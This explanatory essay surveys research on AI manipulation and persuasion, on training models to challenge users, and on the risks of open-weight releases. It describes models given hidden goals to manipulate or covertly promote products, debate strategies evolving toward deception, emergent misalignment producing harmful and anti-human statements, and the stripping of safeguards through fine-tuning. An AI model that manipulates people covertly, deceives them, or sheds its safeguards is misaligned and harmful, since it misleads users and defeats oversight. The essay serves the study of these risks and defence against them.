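Not all persuasion wrongs the person it persuades. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and relies on reasons and evidence that the person can examine. On this definition, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it doesn't respect their ability to decide for themselves. It also leads to a bad outcome if it works and the change is against the person's interests. The EU's AI Act is narrower, banning manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

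Measuring how far people's opinions move doesn't show whether a model manipulated them. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a proprietary model, try to influence people in a study with 10,101 participants. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when they prompted it to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how much they changed people's views on policy. Developers therefore have to examine how a model argues as well as what effect it has.

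In the remote-work example, suppose a model announces that it will argue for the office whatever the evidence. It is then an open devil's advocate, and its one-sidedness isn't manipulation under the definition, because the user knows that someone else could make the opposite case. But the announcement doesn't excuse inventing a study or trying to shame the user into agreeing. Both are attempts to get around the user's judgement, and the user agreed only to hear arguments.

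If a company that rents out offices secretly paid for the same model and presented it as an impartial thinking partner, the model could make exactly the same objections, all of them true. Hiding the goal would still be enough to make this manipulation, because users would assume the model had picked the objections for their relevance and would give them too much weight. People in the number game made the same mistake when they treated the chatbot's chosen examples as neutral evidence.

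A shopping experiment suggests that few users would notice the persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. The researchers built the chatbots by prompting five models, including the open-weight DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B, without fine-tuning them.

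| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

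Hidden promotion was less effective, but its figure was still nearly double the search engine's. The five models didn't differ significantly, so a sponsor wouldn't need a proprietary one. However, the stakes were low. A reader with no strong preference between two novels loses little by taking the chatbot's suggestion, and might resist more when deciding whether to give up working from home.

A model with no sponsor and no instructions to favour either side may still write a strong case for working in the office and a weak one for working from home. Manipulation, as defined here, is deliberate, so if the developer doesn't know about the imbalance, it is bias instead, although the user is just as misled. A developer who has measured the imbalance and releases the model anyway has a weaker excuse.

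### Measuring and reducing uneven treatment

Uneven steelmanning is hard to see in a single conversation because each answer may be defensible by itself. Comparing answers to paired requests, as in Anthropic's test of even-handedness, makes it easier to see. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.5. The model listed ten kinds of harm when asked for an attack on Christianity, but it refused to write a blanket attack on Islam and offered some narrower criticisms, mostly of particular laws, movements and interpretations.

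The researchers built 50 such pairs, including socialism and capitalism, and gun control and gun rights. They asked models to argue for and against each side, and other models scored the answers in two ways. Sentiment consistency measures how similarly a model frames the two sides, including its tone, caveats and demands for evidence. Helpfulness consistency measures how fully it answers each request. A model needs both, because it can score well on the first by hedging about everything, and on the second by writing whatever propaganda the user asks for.

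Phan and colleagues then used LoRA and reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on about 1,000 prompts. Some prompts simply rewarded a full answer. For the others, a judge compared the model's answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to the same question. The reward was

reward = balance score × helpfulness score

where the balance score is highest for an answer midway between the two. Because the scores are multiplied, a perfectly balanced answer that says nothing earns nothing.

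| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the others | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test, whose prompts are quite different. This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning a small open model can help with one part of the job. The researchers also tried a prompt that Anthropic uses to make Claude even-handed. It improved Claude's framing but made its answers less helpful by about as much. That comparison favours training, but it is indirect because they tried the prompt on Claude and not on Qwen.

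The method depends heavily on the two model-written reference answers. If the left-leaning one is more extreme than the right-leaning one, the midpoint will be left of centre. The topics are mostly American. Each test covers a single exchange, so a model could pass and still drift towards one side in a long argument.

Phan and colleagues suggest using the same method against sycophancy, with one reference answer that flatters the user and another that contradicts them. This would come close to training a model to challenge its users. Aiming halfway between the two answers is reasonable where informed people disagree, but when the user is plainly right or plainly wrong, the model should aim for accuracy instead.

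### An argument for rewarding persuasion

Some evidence suggests that a persuasion reward can improve reasoning. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) had open Qwen 2.5 models debate questions about short stories. Two debaters with access to the story defended different answers, and a third model judged the debate without seeing the story. The researchers changed the debaters' prompts but not the models' weights. They began with 35 prompt strategies in seven families, such as logic, flattery and deception. After each tournament, they dropped the worse half of the strategies and had a model write variations on the rest, for 20 generations.

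One version of the experiment selected strategies that won debates, regardless of which answer they defended. The other selected pairs of strategies that helped the judge reach the correct answer. The researchers compared the judge's accuracy on the questions used for selection with its accuracy on new ones. The drop was smaller for the strategies selected for persuasion in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and number of questions, by up to 13.94 percentage points. The researchers think that strategies selected for truth can rely on quirks of the questions used for selection, whereas strategies selected for persuasion must give reasons, which carry over to new questions.

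The persuasion strategies' smaller drop doesn't by itself show that they gave better answers, because the truth strategies often did better on the original questions and so had more room to drop. More importantly, the persuasion strategies frequently did as well or better on new questions, but their clearest advantages came with the smallest model or with only a few questions. With 100 questions and the middle-sized model, the truth strategies had the slightly smaller drop. In one run, deceptive strategies overtook logical ones in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't use persuasion as the only goal, because it can encourage deception.

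These results conflict with the Old Bailey experiment less than they first seem to. A debater who makes something up faces an opponent who has read the same story and wants to win. The Old Bailey prosecutor had no such opponent, and neither does a chatbot that argues alone with its user. Rewarding persuasion is probably safer when someone equally able and informed argues the other side. A developer who wants to reward it could therefore train the model in debates where each side can expose the other's mistakes, and set aside some questions with known answers to check that the judge is becoming more accurate. The released model would still need a substitute for the opponent, such as a second instance that argues for the user's side.

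### Persuasion outside experiments

The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were paid to talk about politics. Long, demanding conversations with a chatbot were the most persuasive, but the researchers caution that nobody knows how many people would choose to have them without being paid. AISI said in December 2025 that there was little evidence of such systems being used for malicious persuasion on a large scale.

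Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's opinions. They had 3,160 American voters use a specially built chatbot, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

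The chatbot had few chances to make its hidden arguments. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned, although the researchers had chosen a topic with many natural openings and added features to create more. The mentions were short. They were also bad for the provider, because people who received them were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

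This is reassuring about ordinary chatbots but less so about ones built to challenge their users. The main obstacle to persuasion in the experiment was that people rarely raised the subject, but someone using a devil's advocate raises it every time and asks for the other side. The effect of the open conversation is therefore a better guide to how persuasive such a tool would be. Offering a free tool for testing one's opinions is probably one of the best ways for a political group or company to get long persuasive conversations.

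The experiment also leaves out the effects of training, because Velez and colleagues changed only the prompt. They note that a company could train a model to be more persuasive. The open-weight model DeepSeek had a strong effect with a prompt alone, shifting opinions by 0.56 standard deviations in a separate test of single conversations about basic income, compared with 0.82 for Claude. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, in experiments that measured whether people signed real petitions.

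### Warnings and labels

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment, run just before the rule took effect, in which this information alone made almost no difference to how persuasive a chatbot was. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a proprietary model that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The model shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying it was AI, which nearly everyone already knew. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

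A more general warning may work about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt a model to persuade and that it may present only one side. This warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48% without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. Also telling participants which side the model would take made no significant difference.

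Other results suggest that the type of question matters. In Salvi and colleagues' study, labels hardly changed which books people chose, and advance warning made no clear difference in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments. Perhaps warnings weaken one-sided arguments about policy more than specific evidence about what happened. If so, a model that openly plays devil's advocate would lose some of its influence over opinions but keep most of its power to correct factual mistakes, which is roughly what its user should want.

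But a warning that halves every shift also weakens the effect of good arguments. If the user in the opening example drops from 70% to 60% instead of 50%, their squared error is 0.16 instead of 0.25 when the claim is true, but 0.36 instead of 0.25 when it is false, because the warning made them discount a good objection. Orchinik and Rand would like to find warnings that help people tell accurate persuasion from misleading persuasion, but their experiments didn't test for this.

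Well-timed warnings may help people resist manipulation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) compared several ways of protecting people from manipulative chatbots, and only a brief warning at the moment of likely manipulation significantly reduced how often they complied. Making people write a response to the warning had no detectable further benefit. People also flagged few of the attempts as manipulation, so a developer who counted only their reports would have underestimated how well the warnings worked.

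The disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested works only if whoever runs the chatbot tells the truth about its instructions. They propose making such statements binding and open to audit, which is feasible for a large company but much harder for an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain it and offer it under a new name, and nobody can recall its weights. A general warning doesn't depend on the operator, since a school, a newspaper or a browser could also give it.

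## What happens to safeguards when the model is modified and released

Training a model to argue can also change how it handles unrelated requests. Most developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Safeguards include these refusals and outside controls, such as filters that screen what users and models write.

A model fine-tuned to question and steelman can lose its safeguards in three ways. Its developer may weaken them by accident, someone else may remove them on purpose, or someone may pass the model on without the warnings that came with it. Testing helps with accidental weakening but does nothing to stop deliberate removal.

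### When harmless training weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could make a model less safe even when the person doing it meant no harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarises some of the work that followed. One group weakened the safeguards of a Llama 2 chat model by fine-tuning it on school mathematics problems. Another concluded that training examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened safeguards the most.

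*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for results like these. After training on harmless examples that they had tended to refuse, three models complied with harmful requests more often under certain conditions. The content of the examples therefore matters less than whether they teach the model to comply where it used to refuse.

A data set that trains a model to challenge users could easily weaken its safeguards. Wang and colleagues trained small models to argue some sides of debate topics that the models had refused to argue. A developer who wants a model to steelman repugnant views has to do much the same. Training on objections to a claim about remote work is probably safer, because few models would refuse to write them.

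Training a model to reason is another useful comparison, since it also aims to improve how the model handles arguments. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Developers had taught the newer models to write out their reasoning through reinforcement learning, imitation of worked examples, or distillation from a stronger model. On one mathematics test, average accuracy rose from 49.8% to 70.8%, but other behaviour often got worse.

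| Measure, with ordinary prompts | Original models | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score (0 to 100) | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Replies with stereotypes | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Moral questions refused | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

The moral questions were harmless ones about whether an action was wrong. Counting only refusals would have made the imitation models look much safer, when they had become more toxic and refused questions they should have answered. Distillation improved one kind of privacy protection, but the safety score on a test of adversarial requests fell from 80% to 20%.

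These figures are averages over models that different developers trained on different data, so they don't isolate the effect of each method. The imitation models also refused about three-quarters of ordinary factual questions, which suggests that some of the damage was general. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that safeguards survive training for better reasoning.

Kini and colleagues also measured how far some of the models had moved from their originals, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

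D(P ‖ Q) = average of log [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)]

Here x is a prompt, P is the new model, Q is the original, and the average is over replies y that the new model writes. Identical models score zero. If each token in a 200-token reply is 10% more probable under the new model, the reply contributes 200 × log 1.1, or about 19. On the moral questions, a small model trained with reinforcement learning scored 19, and one trained by imitation scored 410.

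The models that moved furthest from their originals tended to have the worst problems, but the researchers don't claim that the movement caused them. Small differences also add up over long replies, so a high score is only a warning. The developer of a model meant to question certain claims should expect a high score on those claims, but a high score on recipes or harmful requests would be more worrying. Anyone with both the original and modified weights can run this check without having a human or a model judge the replies.

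### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can change much more than refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. Some of the models then gave harmful advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, although the code was just as insecure. The models seem to have learned from the deception as well as the flaws.

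Later experiments suggest emergent misalignment is less regular than it first seemed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in only two of 12 open models, mainly in the DeepSeek and Qwen families above 200 billion parameters. Larger models were more affected (r = 0.67), although 12 models are too few to measure that relationship precisely. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the improvement on the task.

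Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. When they controlled for reply length, they also found that most of the apparent quick recovery that earlier work had reported from a little good data disappeared. A developer who finds a problem should therefore go back to an earlier copy of the model rather than rely on a quick round of corrective training.

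A single misalignment score can also hide how a model is misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes tests of eight open-weight models fine-tuned on 13 data sets, with harmless data for comparison. The researchers measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and found that two models with the same overall rate could be misaligned in quite different ways.

### Whether contradiction data could have these effects

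No one seems to have published a test of whether training a model to contradict people weakens its refusals or causes emergent misalignment. The answer probably depends on what the training examples contain.

Data that teach a model never to agree may include a reply that invents a flaw in a user's budget when the user correctly says they can't afford a second car. Such a reply misleads the user while appearing to help, as Betley and colleagues' insecure code did. A model trained on many such replies could learn that its job is to work against the user.

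Honest objections are more like the code for the class, because the user has asked for the other side, the model gives real reasons, and nobody is deceived. Including examples in which the model agrees with a sound claim would further weaken the resemblance to the insecure code. Most hobbyists also train models far smaller than the ones in which emergent misalignment was consistent, and shabul's run was short, at 600 steps.

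A narrow reward can still change a small model's behaviour on other tasks. Wei and colleagues rewarded small models for persuading a simulated juror, and the models also made up more claims when selling a house. This is only weak evidence about the effects of training a model to imitate honest objections.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. A developer could train three copies of one model, each on a different set of replies to the same claims: honest objections mixed with agreement, objections to everything, and ordinary answers. The replies should be equally long in each set, given what Rao and colleagues found about length. If only the copy trained to object to everything became more willing to help with harm, or more hostile in unrelated conversations, the constant objections would be the likely cause.

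### How easily people can remove safeguards

Many people don't want the safeguards. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, that users had fine-tuned to lack safeguards. He found them by searching for two words commonly used to label such models, and people can find one in seconds the same way. The count is rough because it may include several copies of the same model and misses any without the labels.

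Researchers working on tamper resistance try to make safeguards harder to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews this work. Developers of new defences often report that their models withstand thousands of harmful training examples or more. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. Steps vary in size, but shabul's hobby project ran for 600. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent.

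Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding safeguards after training. In one project on biological hazards, Casper says, filtering made models about ten times as resistant as earlier post-training methods did. But a model that never learned a subject can still use a document about it if someone supplies one. Casper and colleagues also conclude that filtering can keep out knowledge of a whole scientific field but doesn't durably prevent simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests.

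A developer can leave texts about pathogens out of the training data, but a model that had never seen a persuasive argument would be useless for finding objections. Because finding objections and writing propaganda use the same skill, it is hard to release a model that challenges its users' reasoning but can't be modified to produce propaganda.

Developers of challenging models also get little information about how fragile their starting model is. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open models from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tests of deliberately fine-tuning the model for harm, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Some developers may have done more than they reported. The documentation for Qwen3, which both theprint and andreiski used,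 has at most three sentences on choosing safe data and nothing on tampering.

### What changes when the model runs at home

Running a model locally removes several controls, and most of what the user gains comes from their absence.

| What the provider of a hosted model can do | With a downloaded copy | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor conversations for signs of harm | Only the user sees them | Privacy |
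| Ban an account | There is no account | Access that nobody can cut off |
| Update the model for everyone | The user decides whether to replace it | A model that stays the same |
| Withdraw the model | Existing copies still work | A tool that outlives its developer |

Users can also switch off any filter that comes with a downloaded model.

The ability to recall a model matters even when nobody has bad intentions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic and to encourage self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month. If OpenAI had found the same fault in that model, it could have published a corrected version, but it couldn't have made anyone install it.

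A model that always objects could do similar harm by arguing against someone's decision to stop drinking or to see a doctor about their depression. This is a realistic worry, since a Llama 2 model told Cai or a colleague that quitting smoking was stupid. A company might notice such conversations and change the model, but nobody can do that for a copy on a laptop, so the developer has to train and test for these cases before publishing.

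The privacy of running a model locally is still valuable. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, argues that models on people's own devices could slow the erosion of privacy and autonomy. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* goes further and describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user.

The same privacy protects people who do serious harm. According to Casper, the Internet Watch Foundation has observed that people who make sexual images of children with AI prefer open models, because the models run offline with little chance of detection. People who follow bad advice from an anonymous fine-tune also usually have no company to hold responsible. Artzi points out that Hugging Face did have someone to turn to when an OpenAI model hacked it.

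### How warnings get lost

Suppose a developer publishes a devil's-advocate model and clearly states that it argues one side and sometimes invents flaws. Someone else compresses it to run on a phone and uploads it under a new name, with only a few lines about memory use. A third person builds it into an app called an "honest thinking partner". The app's users then don't know that the model was trained to disagree with them, even if nobody intended any harm.

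This can happen because the warning is usually in a separate document, while the behaviour is in the weights. Casper and colleagues note that open models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several countries, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a fault. Tracing a model's origin is also difficult. Developers can build an identifying mark into a model, but fine-tuning or compression may make it undetectable. Researchers can check whether two models are related by comparing their weights, but mapping every model on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons.

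Licences only partly prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. If Meta can't enforce its licence, a hobbyist is unlikely to manage it. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models therefore encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model, who still have to pass the warnings on.

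A developer could also train the model to tell any user who asks that it argues one side on purpose. The model would still do this after being renamed, and probably after being compressed, but further fine-tuning might remove the behavior.

### What the model adds to existing risks

A published model can be dangerous without making the world more dangerous, if people could already do the same harm with something else. Its marginal risk is

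marginal risk = expected harm if the model is published − expected harm if it is not

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, tested it, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that each company applies this standard without outside oversight, and that the standard shifts with each release, because every release becomes part of what is "already available" when the next developer decides. If ten releases in a row each raise the expected harm by 5%, which may seem negligible each time, the total rises by about 63%.

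A fine-tuned devil's advocate probably adds very little for a bad actor who already has the base model. They can prompt the base model to argue for anything, and if it refuses, they can download one of the thousands of models that don't. Hackenburg and colleagues' open models became little or no more persuasive from imitating persuasive conversations, but clearly more persuasive when a reward model chose among their replies. A developer who has built such a reward model should therefore be more cautious about publishing it than about publishing a model trained only to imitate objections.

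Marginal risk is different for ordinary users. Someone looking for a tool to test their business plan wouldn't otherwise download a model without safeguards. If fine-tuning has weakened the published model's refusals or made it hostile, the existence of 7,000 worse models doesn't reduce the risk to that user. Their marginal risk is the difference in risk between the published model and whatever they would have used instead.

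A model's good reputation can also add risk. If a model trained to challenge users' reasoning becomes known for fairness, a political group can train a copy to be slightly weaker on one side and distribute it as the same tool. The group could have modified the base model in the same way, but that version wouldn't have inherited a reputation for honest criticism.

### The dispute over open weights

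The argument over whether developers should release powerful open models became much more heated in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the cause was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models.

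Technology companies responded with an open letter, published by Microsoft as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories argue that open models make AI cheaper, increase competition and let customers control their own data. They admit that open weights have "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace, but say that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that open ones let many more people find faults and build defences.

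Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in Anthropic's statement of 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Amodei worries about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, since open ones are harder to guard and monitor and nobody can withdraw them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. A biological attack might take much less time than developing and distributing a vaccine.

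In the full headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Mandatory testing isn't a ban, but it could have a similar effect on the most capable open models. A closed model with a dangerous ability might pass because its provider filters requests and monitors users. Those protections can't be relied on for an open model with the same ability, so a fair test would have to assume that someone will remove its safeguards. Astral Codex Ten reported in August that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, which would soon make this a practical problem.

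Astral Codex Ten itself stays neutral. It argues that the first serious crimes committed with open models will probably be limited and that governments will react quickly once they happen, so a ban beforehand isn't worth the political effort. It concedes that AI might improve so fast that no small disaster comes first as a warning. Özcan and colleagues prefer not to wait, and propose tiers of release, with stricter conditions for more capable models and perhaps access only for verified users in the top tier.

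Almost everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Artzi notes that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, that Nvidia benefits when many companies train models, and that academics like him need open models for their research. He also discloses that he works for Google DeepMind. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to testable claims, such as claims about whether defenders gain more than attackers.

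A small model fine-tuned to argue would fall well below the level that worries either side. Amodei refers approvingly to proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The dispute matters more for which models developers can build on. Phan, Wei, theprint and andreiski all started from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, so American restrictions on Chinese models could remove one of the most popular starting points. China could also restrict its own models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that Xi Jinping called in July for countries to encourage open source and also to "ensure security and controllability".

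In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Neither the letter nor Amodei's testing proposal deals with political persuasion, so for now it is up to publishers to check whether their models argue fairly.

### What a careful publisher can do

The most useful step against accidents is to run the same safety tests on the model before and after fine-tuning. Kini and colleagues recommend this for reasoning models, with tests that cover stereotyping, toxicity and privacy as well as refusals. For a model trained to challenge users, the tests should also include harmless requests that it should answer and healthy decisions that it shouldn't oppose. The developer should run the tests with and without the prompt that tells the model to challenge users, because users may change or remove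 it.

The tests need to be large enough to detect a small drop in refusals. If the original model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and the fine-tuned one refuses 90, the five-point difference could be chance, because its margin of error is about seven points. With 1,000 requests at the same rates, the margin is just over two points. The developer should also save copies of the model during training and test those, since an earlier copy may argue nearly as well and have fewer problems. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss accidental damage, so a clean result makes damage less likely but doesn't rule it out.

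Publishing the training data lets other people find causes that these tests can't. They can count how often the example replies agree with the user, check whether the objections are true, and see whether the arguments for one political side are weaker. They can also train a newer model on the same data. The data would help a propagandist very little, because any good model can write one-sided arguments on request. But if the examples include real people's conversations about their beliefs or relationships, the developer needs those people's permission, and it may be better to publish only a description of the data.

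A model card should give the starting model, the data, the test results and the prompt. For this kind of model, the most important figures are how often it objects to correct claims and how often it objects to incorrect ones. The card should also say that the model may argue against good decisions and isn't suitable for someone in a crisis. These warnings can help people who read the card, including app developers, but not users who never see it.

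Tests for political bias need paired requests that seek the same help for opposite sides, like those used by Anthropic and by Phan and colleagues. The developer should run these before and after training too. When Kini and colleagues tested models with ordinary prompts, those trained to reason by reinforcement learning gave stereotyped replies about three times as often as the originals, and distilled models about twice as often, although imitation made little difference. A model can therefore become more biased even if nobody intended to teach it anything about social groups. Stereotyping is not the same as political bias, but this result is a good reason to check for political bias as well. Publishing the scores separately for each side would also help people notice if someone later distributes a slanted copy.

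A publisher can also release the model in stages. They could first host it for a few dozen testers who agree to have their conversations read, and publish the weights only after fixing any problems. Once the weights are public, the publisher can no longer correct the model for everyone. A developer who used LoRA can publish only the small added matrices and name the base model they belong to. Removing the matrices restores the original model exactly, so users can compare the two versions and see what the training changed. Publishing the matrices separately also makes the model's origin easier to trace, but other people can still merge them into the base model and upload the result, which removes this advantage.

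None of these steps stops someone from deliberately removing the safeguards, and a small publisher has no reliable way to prevent this. But the publisher can avoid releasing a new model when a good prompt works as well. A prompt can still produce cruel or one-sided replies, so it needs testing too, but it can't cause the lasting damage that fine-tuning can. Users can also read the prompt, see that it tells the model to disagree, and use it with a better model later.
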